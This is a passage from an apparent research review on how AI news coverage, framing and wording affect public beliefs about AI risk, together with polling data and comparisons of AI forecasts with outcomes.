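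An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe in both studies that reported this rating, but the change was small. On the five-point scale, the average rose by 0.25, or 6% of the scale's range, which is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was only about 3% of the range and was not statistically significant after the correction.

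It is also hard to say exactly which belief changed. For the capability question, respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, and someone could think AI capable of causing a catastrophe but believe it never will. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might also mix likelihood with impact, so they then asked about each separately. The paper's main text gives no estimate of how much the headlines changed the rated likelihood of catastrophe within ten years, although that would be the closest measure of belief about risk.

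### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi designed their studies to test the distraction hypothesis, a common complaint that stories about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies. Jones made much the same complaint about the coverage of Hubinger's 10% estimate.

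In Study 1, people who read about catastrophe rated AI more capable of causing immediate harms as well. If the hypothesis is right, reading about catastrophe should instead have made them less concerned about those harms.

Study 2 gives the hypothesis its best support. People who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the result than a p-value 0.001 above that threshold. It had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category, and its estimate was slightly positive and well within the range of chance.

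People in every group remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. They rated immediate harms as more likely and thought AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same. People probably consider human extinction worse than job losses, so the scale may leave too little room above harms they already rate as very serious.

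The studies are good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about readers, but it can also be a claim about institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Stories about extinction could therefore crowd out stories about bias even if no reader came to care less about bias. Experiments on legislators address part of this question, since legislators have to choose between such priorities.

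### Articles that take one side

Reading a single sentence about AI seems to have very little effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and the rest read neither.

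Support for AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. Pictures had no effect on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with images of Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening one came with killer machines from films.

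Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, another group of American researchers tested mock news articles of just over 400 words. One had the headline "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and the other covered the negative side of the same subjects, such as health care and education. A control group read only a definition. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life.

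The positive article raised these ratings by 0.40 points on average and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. Support for AI's development also rose after the positive article and fell after the negative one. The negative article increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one did not reduce it.

The comparison with the control group is flawed, however, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and control participants had no article to read. The final sample had 829 people who read the positive article, 877 who read the negative one and 1,330 controls. If the groups started out equal in size, this rule and an attention check removed at least a third of each article group and a smaller share of the controls. The remaining readers may have been more patient than the controls, or more interested in AI. The 1.2-point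 gap between the two articles is more trustworthy, because the rule applied equally to both.

In a German experiment, *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 1,150 people each read one of six short newspaper articles with headlines. The articles presented workplace robots as good or bad for workers' safety, autonomy or job security. The framing shifted people's ratings of the robots' risks, benefits and overall value, not just their impressions of the text.

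It also changed how those ratings were related. After a positive article, the benefits people saw counted towards the robots' overall value regardless of how risky they thought the robots were, but after a negative one, benefits counted for less among people who saw high risks. So a frightening article may both add a worry and weaken the appeal of benefits the reader already accepts. Everyone in the experiment read an article, though, so the results can't show whether the positive articles reassured people or the negative ones alarmed them.

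### AI and the environment

The biggest shift in a specific belief came from an experiment on AI's environmental effects, a subject few people had probably thought much about. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short positive or negative text on the subject, or no text. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with good policy. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search could use as much electricity as Ireland.

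These are emphasis frames, since AI could save energy in buildings while data centres use more of it. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised ratings by about 21 points and the negative text lowered them by about 29, so the average rating was positive or negative depending on which paragraph participants read.

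Support for policies moved less. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by about 5 points on a similar scale. Brodeur and colleagues also write in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined effect of the two positive texts, about 4 points, was not statistically significant. The positive text did raise support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, by 15 points. The text had praised almost exactly this technology, which suggests that people apply what they read mainly to closely related questions.

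The negative text also lowered ratings of AI's impact on humanity by about 10 points, while the positive text had no clear effect on them. Negative texts also had larger effects than positive ones in the experiment with 400-word articles. This may mean that bad news about AI affects opinion more than good news, but the researchers could not make the opposing texts equally strong. For example, a comparison between a technology's electricity use and a whole country's is more vivid than an 8% saving by 2050.

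Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made little difference. People who read either version felt slightly less informed about AI and the environment than the control group, who read nothing. That could be a healthy response if they had realized that the subject was more complicated than they thought.

### News of AI advances

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested whether people's trust in an advance differs when it involves AI. They surveyed 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel. Half read three excerpts from news and science websites about AI advances in language, medicine and relationships. The other half read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. After each excerpt, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they trusted the advance.

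People trusted the AI advances less in every field, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, so the gap in relationships is very large. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a plain-language account of the study, suggests that better communication could narrow the gap between AI's perceived and actual risks.

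But the excerpts in each pair differed in much more than whether they were about AI. In the relationships pair, one excerpt described chatbots such as Replika that people use as romantic partners, and the other explained how brain chemicals such as oxytocin contribute to love. Many people would hesitate to "trust" a product that imitates a partner, however well they understood it, whereas trusting a finding about the brain only means believing it. The language pair has a similar problem, because it matched an excerpt about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one about research on how babies learn to speak.

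The two medical excerpts were the most alike. One described an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and the other described a possible treatment for ovarian cancer. They also produced by far the smallest gap, which suggests that much of the distrust in the other fields was a reaction to the particular uses of AI. A cleaner experiment would describe the same cancer test to everyone and mention AI in only half the descriptions.

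Nikolova and Angrisani also asked about fear, excitement, understanding and benefit to humanity. Together, differences in these answers statistically accounted for about 90% of the trust gap in medicine, with excitement contributing most. In language, fear contributed most. But participants answered these questions at the same time as the trust question, so some may have felt excited because they trusted the advance.

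### When readers see both sides

Outside experiments, people who read a warning about AI often see a rebuttal too. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, participants who read both a warning and a rebuttal responded much like those who read neither, as we would expect if the two cancelled each other out.

A counterargument may sometimes do more than cancel the original argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test in which Americans read arguments that AI is an existential risk. When the researchers added counterarguments, people more often lowered their estimates of the risk than raised them. Without them, people became slightly more likely to raise their estimates. The post calls this a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking, so it is little more than a reason to run a better experiment.

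Such a reversal has at least two possible explanations. The counterarguments may have been more convincing than the arguments, or people may have taken the mere existence of an objection as a sign that the original case was weak. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help separate these explanations. The answer matters for AI news because a reporter who adds one sceptical quotation to a story about risk could be restoring balance or could be leaving readers less worried than they were before reading it.

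People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can hear objections and still end up very worried. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk and two-sided discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 89 attendees who answered both surveys gave a median estimate afterwards of a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Because the estimate is conditional on unimpeded development, it is not a prediction of what will happen. People who attend such an event are also not typical of newspaper readers.

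### Message tests by campaign groups

Campaigners also test messages, but their aim is to find the ones that persuade people. Those seeking tighter regulation count a rise in concern as a success whether or not the concern is justified. Their results are still useful evidence about persuasion.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 test in which 500 American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The material included a CNN interview with Stephen Hawking and a Vox article that summarised the case for worry in 500 words.

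The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise the material caused. People who answer the same question before and after a warning can easily guess which way their answer is expected to move. The Observatory also counted every increase as greater awareness and grouped decreases with no change. An article that made half its readers raise their estimates and the other half lower them would therefore be recorded as raising awareness in half its readers.

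Before seeing the material, over 90% of participants did not mention AI or robots when asked to list likely causes of human extinction, according to a comment by a member of the Existential Risk Observatory. Part of the increase may therefore have come from making people consider a possibility they had overlooked.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), another campaign study, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

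Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. But forced choices only rank messages against each other, so all 18 messages could have moved people to act, or none of them. The researchers did not measure participants' beliefs about AI before or after, so the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that catastrophe headlines raise people's sense of what AI could do. Someone can accept that AI might cause a disaster and still find a message about their job more compelling.

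With only three messages per theme, a single badly written one can also make a whole theme look unconvincing. This nearly happened with mental health, where one message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average. People chose the other two as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Larger tests can reduce this problem by using more messages. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026), for example, describes survey experiments with 8,255 American adults, part of the research behind its advice on how to talk about AI.

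### Does human-like wording change beliefs?

The experiments described so far varied what the text said about AI, while others kept the content roughly the same and varied how human the system sounded. Few researchers have tested whether phrases such as "the model thinks" change what readers believe, though many critics of AI coverage assume they make readers overestimate AI systems. The AnthroScore study found more of this language in news headlines than in research abstracts.

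The most thorough test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which ran from January to May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory writing about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set into two versions. In one version they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

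Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. After dropping people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 718 participants across these four versions. Another 97 read a packet of articles about AI's dangers, for a total of 815.

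#### Bayes factors

The researchers wanted to know whether the wording had no effect, and an ordinary significance test can't establish that. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or only that the study was too small to detect one. They therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

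A Bayes factor of 7 here means that the data are seven times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one, and 1/7 means that they are seven times as likely if there is an effect. A value near 1 means that the data hardly favour either hypothesis. By a common rule of thumb, values between 1/3 and 3 are too weak to support a firm conclusion.

The Bayes factor also shows how far someone should change their mind, because it multiplies their starting odds. Suppose a person is 80% sure that reading about AI's dangers will change people's views on whether AI will replace workers, which means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an effect. For the 97 people who read the warning packet, the Bayes factor on that question was about 7 in favour of no change. The new odds are 4 to 7, so the person should now be about 36% sure.

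Bayes factors have a weakness too, because they depend on which effect sizes researchers assume are plausible. If researchers expect large effects, a small real effect can look like no effect. Here the researchers repeated the analysis with expected effects 50% smaller and 50% larger, and mostly reached the same conclusions.

#### What the wording changed

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on the question about teachers. Human-like wording probably has little immediate effect on these views, but a small effect on beliefs about chatbots remains possible.

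The warning packet seemed to have more effect. Its readers came to see AI's impact on society less positively and became less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37 respectively, though these measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change.

The researchers' conclusion that content matters more than wording is plausible, but they analysed the warning packet by comparing the same 97 people before and after reading it, without a control group. The questions on safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone answered the same set first. If the second set drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The 718 other participants answered the same surveys, so the researchers could have used them as a comparison. The result on social impact is more convincing because that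 question was the same in both surveys.

The evidence was inconclusive on whether the warning packet changed people's agreement that humans could lose control of AI, which was the question closest to a belief about catastrophic risk. The clearest change was in people's general judgement of whether AI is good or bad, which they could revise without changing their estimate of any particular danger.

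#### When machine-like wording raises trust

The small effect of human-like wording agrees with earlier work. Inie and colleagues (2024) found that human-like descriptions of AI products made no overall difference to how much people trusted them.

Two German experiments from August 2025 produced a more complicated result. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, first had 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

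The researchers report that machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points. But their statistical model treats the risk article without any special wording as the baseline, so this figure applies only to the risk article. Adding up the model's estimates gives the following differences in trust from that baseline, for someone with an average score for attitudes, knowledge and experience of AI:

| Article | No special wording | Human-like wording | Machine-like wording |
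|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Stressing progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

In the progress article, machine-like wording made no difference. Five of the six versions fall within 0.2 points of one another, and the plain risk article is the exception. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that machine-like wording reassured people who had just read about risks. They may be right, but the result depends heavily on one group of roughly 140 people, and another experiment should repeat it before editors draw lessons from it.

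The wording also served a different purpose from the wording in the American study. Calling a chatbot precise and objective praises its work, whereas replacing "how they think" with "the mechanisms behind them" is meant to leave the claim unchanged. A reader who trusts a chatbot more when it is described as precise is responding to information about its quality, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

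In the second German experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about another subject. The chatbot was either "Kai", with a human face and a friendly manner, or "InfoBot", with a picture of a chip and a drier style. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai but did not trust it more. The article's framing had no clear direct effect on trust either. This could mean that news matters less once people have tried a system themselves, but the article and the conversation covered such different subjects that it is hard to be sure.

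### How long the effects last

None of these experiments included a follow-up weeks later to check whether participants' answers had changed again. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not check whether the effects of its own material did. Later reading may reverse the 29-point shift in belief that followed one paragraph on energy use.

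Experiments that show people a single story could also understate the effect of AI news. Most participants had probably already seen many stories about AI. One more warning may have little effect on someone who has read a hundred, even if those hundred changed their beliefs a great deal. The control group has read similar stories, so comparing the two groups can't measure the combined effect of that earlier news. Researchers could estimate it better by sending people different news for several months, but that would be expensive, and participants would still see other news.

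The experiments also made people read more attentively than usual. Some studies excluded participants who read too quickly or failed a comprehension test. This is a sensible way to measure the effect a text can have on attentive readers, but a poor way to estimate its effect on people who see it in a feed.

### Did participants say what they thought researchers wanted?

Participants may guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a particular problem when people answer the same question before and after reading something, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's test. Random assignment offers only limited protection, because people who read five alarming headlines and then answer questions about AI's dangers can guess the purpose without knowing that other groups exist.

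The experiment on AI and the environment gives some evidence that participants weren't simply repeating the text's message back. They also rated what the text implied about AI's impact, and those ratings averaged above 70 for the positive versions and below −70 for the negative ones. Their own views averaged roughly 29 and −21, so they had understood the message but moved only part of the way towards it.

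### Whether beliefs became more accurate

None of the experiments tested whether people's beliefs moved closer to the truth. Participants mostly gave ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or from one to ten. Researchers can't score these ratings against events because they aren't probabilities, so rating an event's likelihood seven out of ten isn't the same as forecasting a 70% chance.

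The Existential Risk Observatory did ask for probabilities, so we can say when the change would have been an improvement. For someone who moved from 13.5% to 20.3%, the expected Brier score improves if the true chance of extinction from AI this century is above the midpoint, 16.9%, and gets worse if it is below. Experts' estimates fall on both sides of 16.9%, so the test can't show whether the material informed people or misled them.

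To study beliefs about capability, researchers could randomly show people either the 100% or the 70% headline about GPT-6.2 Astra, then ask them to predict how the model did on ten tasks for which the results are already known. Comparing the predictions with the results would show which headline gives readers a more accurate idea of what the model can do.

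## What surveys show about public belief, news use and accuracy

Forecasting studies let researchers check some beliefs about AI against what happened. Most forecasters, including many experts, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Polls show widespread alarm about human extinction from AI, but nobody can yet tell whether that alarm is excessive.

### American polls in September 2026

The polling firm Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* ("Poll: most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real", 2026). It said 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small, and 7% saw no risk.

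The first two groups add up to 63%, and editors wrote quite different headlines about that figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported what people believed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described that belief as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror. But someone can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it.

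Older evidence suggests a large difference between expressing concern about AI and worrying about it in daily life. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. A YouGov poll from about the same time found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. As Rethink Priorities points out, a "concerned" person might think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible if it happened, or actually feel anxious about it.

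A more recent result has the same ambiguity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at the university, said that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

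Political differences have also grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. AI improved greatly in those three years, but only liberals became more concerned, so that progress alone can't explain the change. Liberals and conservatives may have seen different news, or reacted differently to the same news.

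CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes an American public that wants AI companies to slow development but not stop it, and that is optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. In the Politico poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take risks to stay ahead.

### How much the wording matters

In spring 2023, YouGov and Rethink Priorities both asked Americans about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. YouGov tried three wordings, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signers, and found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a question that said "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and gave the view of others who disagreed.

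Rethink Priorities suggests its more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. But one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause. Poll results can differ by more than this even when the wording hardly changes. Monmouth University asked in January 2023 whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. When Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months later, 70% were. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give different versions to random halves of the same sample.

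Wording more convincingly explains a much larger gap between two surveys. Monmouth found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. It also offered fewer answers, and 46% chose equal amounts of good and harm. Many of them might have chosen "slightly more good" if it had been an option.

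Time limits also affect answers, and reasonably so, because more can go wrong over a longer period. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov's question had no time limit, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. The 9% from 2023 and the 63% from 2026 therefore can't be compared to measure a change in belief.

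The same goes for the pause. In September 2026, 48% of the Politico poll's respondents supported one, which looks like a slight fall from 51%, but Sputnik reports that each answer in that poll included a reason: pause because the systems are already advanced enough, or continue because AI can bring benefits. Someone who wanted a pause because AI might kill everyone had to choose an answer that gave a different reason.

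The way people enter a number can change their estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) cites a survey that gave people comparisons, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and found a median estimate of the risk of 1 in 15 million. Nobody could give that answer on a scale of whole percentages, where the smallest choice above zero is 1 in 100. People who think a risk is tiny may type "1%" because it looks like a small number.

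### Why expert opinion is a weak yardstick

One way to judge the public's beliefs is to compare them with experts' beliefs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 that the panel answered in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026.

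Panellists used a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the public expected less of AI than experts did, and the gap barely changed over nine months of AI news. The gap between experts and the general public may be wider, because most of the 1,400 public participants were engaged volunteers from the institute's earlier studies, though it reweighted their answers.

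This is hard to reconcile with the September polls. Extinction would surely count as a 10, yet the public panel's average was close to "credit cards", while 63% of Americans in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and a person might call a 5% chance of extinction "moderate" because the outcome is so bad. Some people may also hold both beliefs without ever having compared them.

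When the public and experts disagree, the experts are more likely to be right about what current AI systems can do, but their advantage is much less clear for predictions about the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen) and selection bias among the problems with expert surveys. It also reports that the median forecast for the arrival of human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey reported in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The respondents may have learned from events, or they may have continued an old habit of predicting that such AI is about 15 to 25 years away.

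Experts also disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A researcher who recruits experts from AI safety groups will therefore get a different standard for judging accuracy from one who recruits at a general computing conference.

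Some published expert figures are easy to misread. One question in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. A panellist who was certain that progress would fall midway between two scenarios might predict an even split. The 50% would then be the share of the panel expected to choose each scenario, not the probability of that scenario. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

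### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Checking forecasts against events avoids the need to trust experts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from the LEAP panel, a survey of AI researchers, statements by company leaders and his own predictions. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, whose forecast was higher than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July.

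AI surprised experts most in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

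Although forecasters underestimated some things, Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Someone who believed every headline about AI's mathematical ability and mass unemployment would have been right about the mathematics but, so far, wrong about unemployment.

Todd's exercise has several limits. He chose which forecasts to score, and some were his own. He mostly compared central estimates with results, so forecasters who gave wide ranges got little credit for admitting uncertainty. The article's date also favours his conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high still had two months to come true.

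The errors aren't independent either, because if progress speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue can all turn out too low. Todd's evidence therefore supports the claim that people underestimated AI progress in this period more strongly than the claim that they always underestimate it.

Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

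| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

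Their predictions were close on mathematics, too high on one test and too low on two. They also expected the public to care far more about technology than it did. Perhaps people who think about AI all day overestimate how much others do. The low figure suggests that people can express concern about AI when a pollster raises it and still consider the cost of living or crime more important.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Even so, a reader who believed the scenario would have had a more accurate idea of what was coming than one who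 believed the typical researcher.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored an older, more formal test, its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four were about AI benchmarks, including whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

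If an event happens, a forecast of 9.7% gets a Brier score of about 0.82, and a forecast of 24.6% gets about 0.57. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But even good forecasters will sometimes give a low chance to things that happen, since about one in ten events with a 10% chance should occur. The four outcomes here also all reflected the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones.

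The tournament also tested a group of educated members of the public. They were much less accurate than the other participants across all the scored questions, which covered AI as well as subjects such as climate technology and weapons. The gap was similar in size to that between an average participant and one near the bottom 3%. This is some of the most direct evidence that the public forecasts badly, but it doesn't separate AI questions from the rest.

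Older studies give a more mixed picture. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a survey of 352 AI researchers six years later and judges their forecasts "just right" overall. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power. Editors therefore could not correct the public's errors simply by making every AI headline more impressive.

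### What people know about how AI works

People can also be wrong about present-day AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked how language models such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers: by predicting, by following a fixed set of rules, or by using a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Respondents could earn a reward for choosing correctly.

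Only 24% chose prediction, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. Many people therefore seem to have a mistaken idea of how these systems work, rather than no idea at all. The question is a little unfair, though, because engineers took some inspiration from the brain when designing neural networks.

The same people made the opposite error about robots. Most overestimated how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers, and only about 12% came within five robots of the correct figure. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce employment, while 24% expected it to create jobs. Battiston and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center has found similar pessimism among Americans. A person could easily underestimate how fast language models will improve and overestimate how many factory jobs robots have already taken.

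After these questions, the researchers randomly gave some people a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation. An optimistic statement reduced the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, while a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points and a balanced one raised it by 4.0. In the statements, the politician argued for a view of the future but didn't correct mistakes about language models or robots, so the experiment can't show whether better-informed people would want different policies.

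The survey also suggests that people may not act on the opinions they state. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

### News use and concern about AI

If headlines shape beliefs, people who follow more AI news should hold different beliefs from people who follow less. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference in one survey of 1,000 American adults from August 2023. About 45% were very concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election, and 39% were somewhat concerned.

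People reported how often they came across AI news on a seven-step scale, from never to several times an hour. Each step up multiplied the odds of being concerned by 1.28. For example, if 80% of people at one step were concerned, about 84% would be concerned at the next. Having used tools such as ChatGPT made no clear difference to how likely people were to be concerned.

The researchers also asked which version of ChatGPT was the latest. The odds of concern were about a third lower among those who knew, but so few people in the sample were unconcerned that chance could explain the gap. The survey therefore doesn't show whether knowledge affects concern. People who got AI news from television were more likely to be concerned than those who did not, and the difference was largest among those aged 65 and over.

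Yan and colleagues counted "don't know" answers as not concerned, which may have inflated the link between AI news and concern. Those answers made up over 40% of the group they called unconcerned. People who never see AI news are probably more likely to say they don't know, so news could appear to make people worried when they had only learned enough from it to have an opinion.

The researchers also write in a heading that AI news consumption "contributes to rising concerns", which is a causal claim based on a survey that questioned people only once. Elsewhere they are more careful and warn that other factors could explain the correlation. For example, people who are already worried may look for worrying news.

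A survey can find more worry about AI among people who follow AI news every day even if headlines have changed no one's mind. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are worried about AI. Worried people are more interested, so 60% of them follow AI news every day, compared with 40% of the rest. Of the 500 daily followers, 300 (60%) are then worried, compared with 200 (40%) of the other 500.

Selection can create the same pattern even if worry doesn't make anyone read more. For example, a programmer may read about AI for work and worry about it because of the job market. Someone who follows elections closely may watch more television news of every kind and worry more about anything that could disrupt an election.

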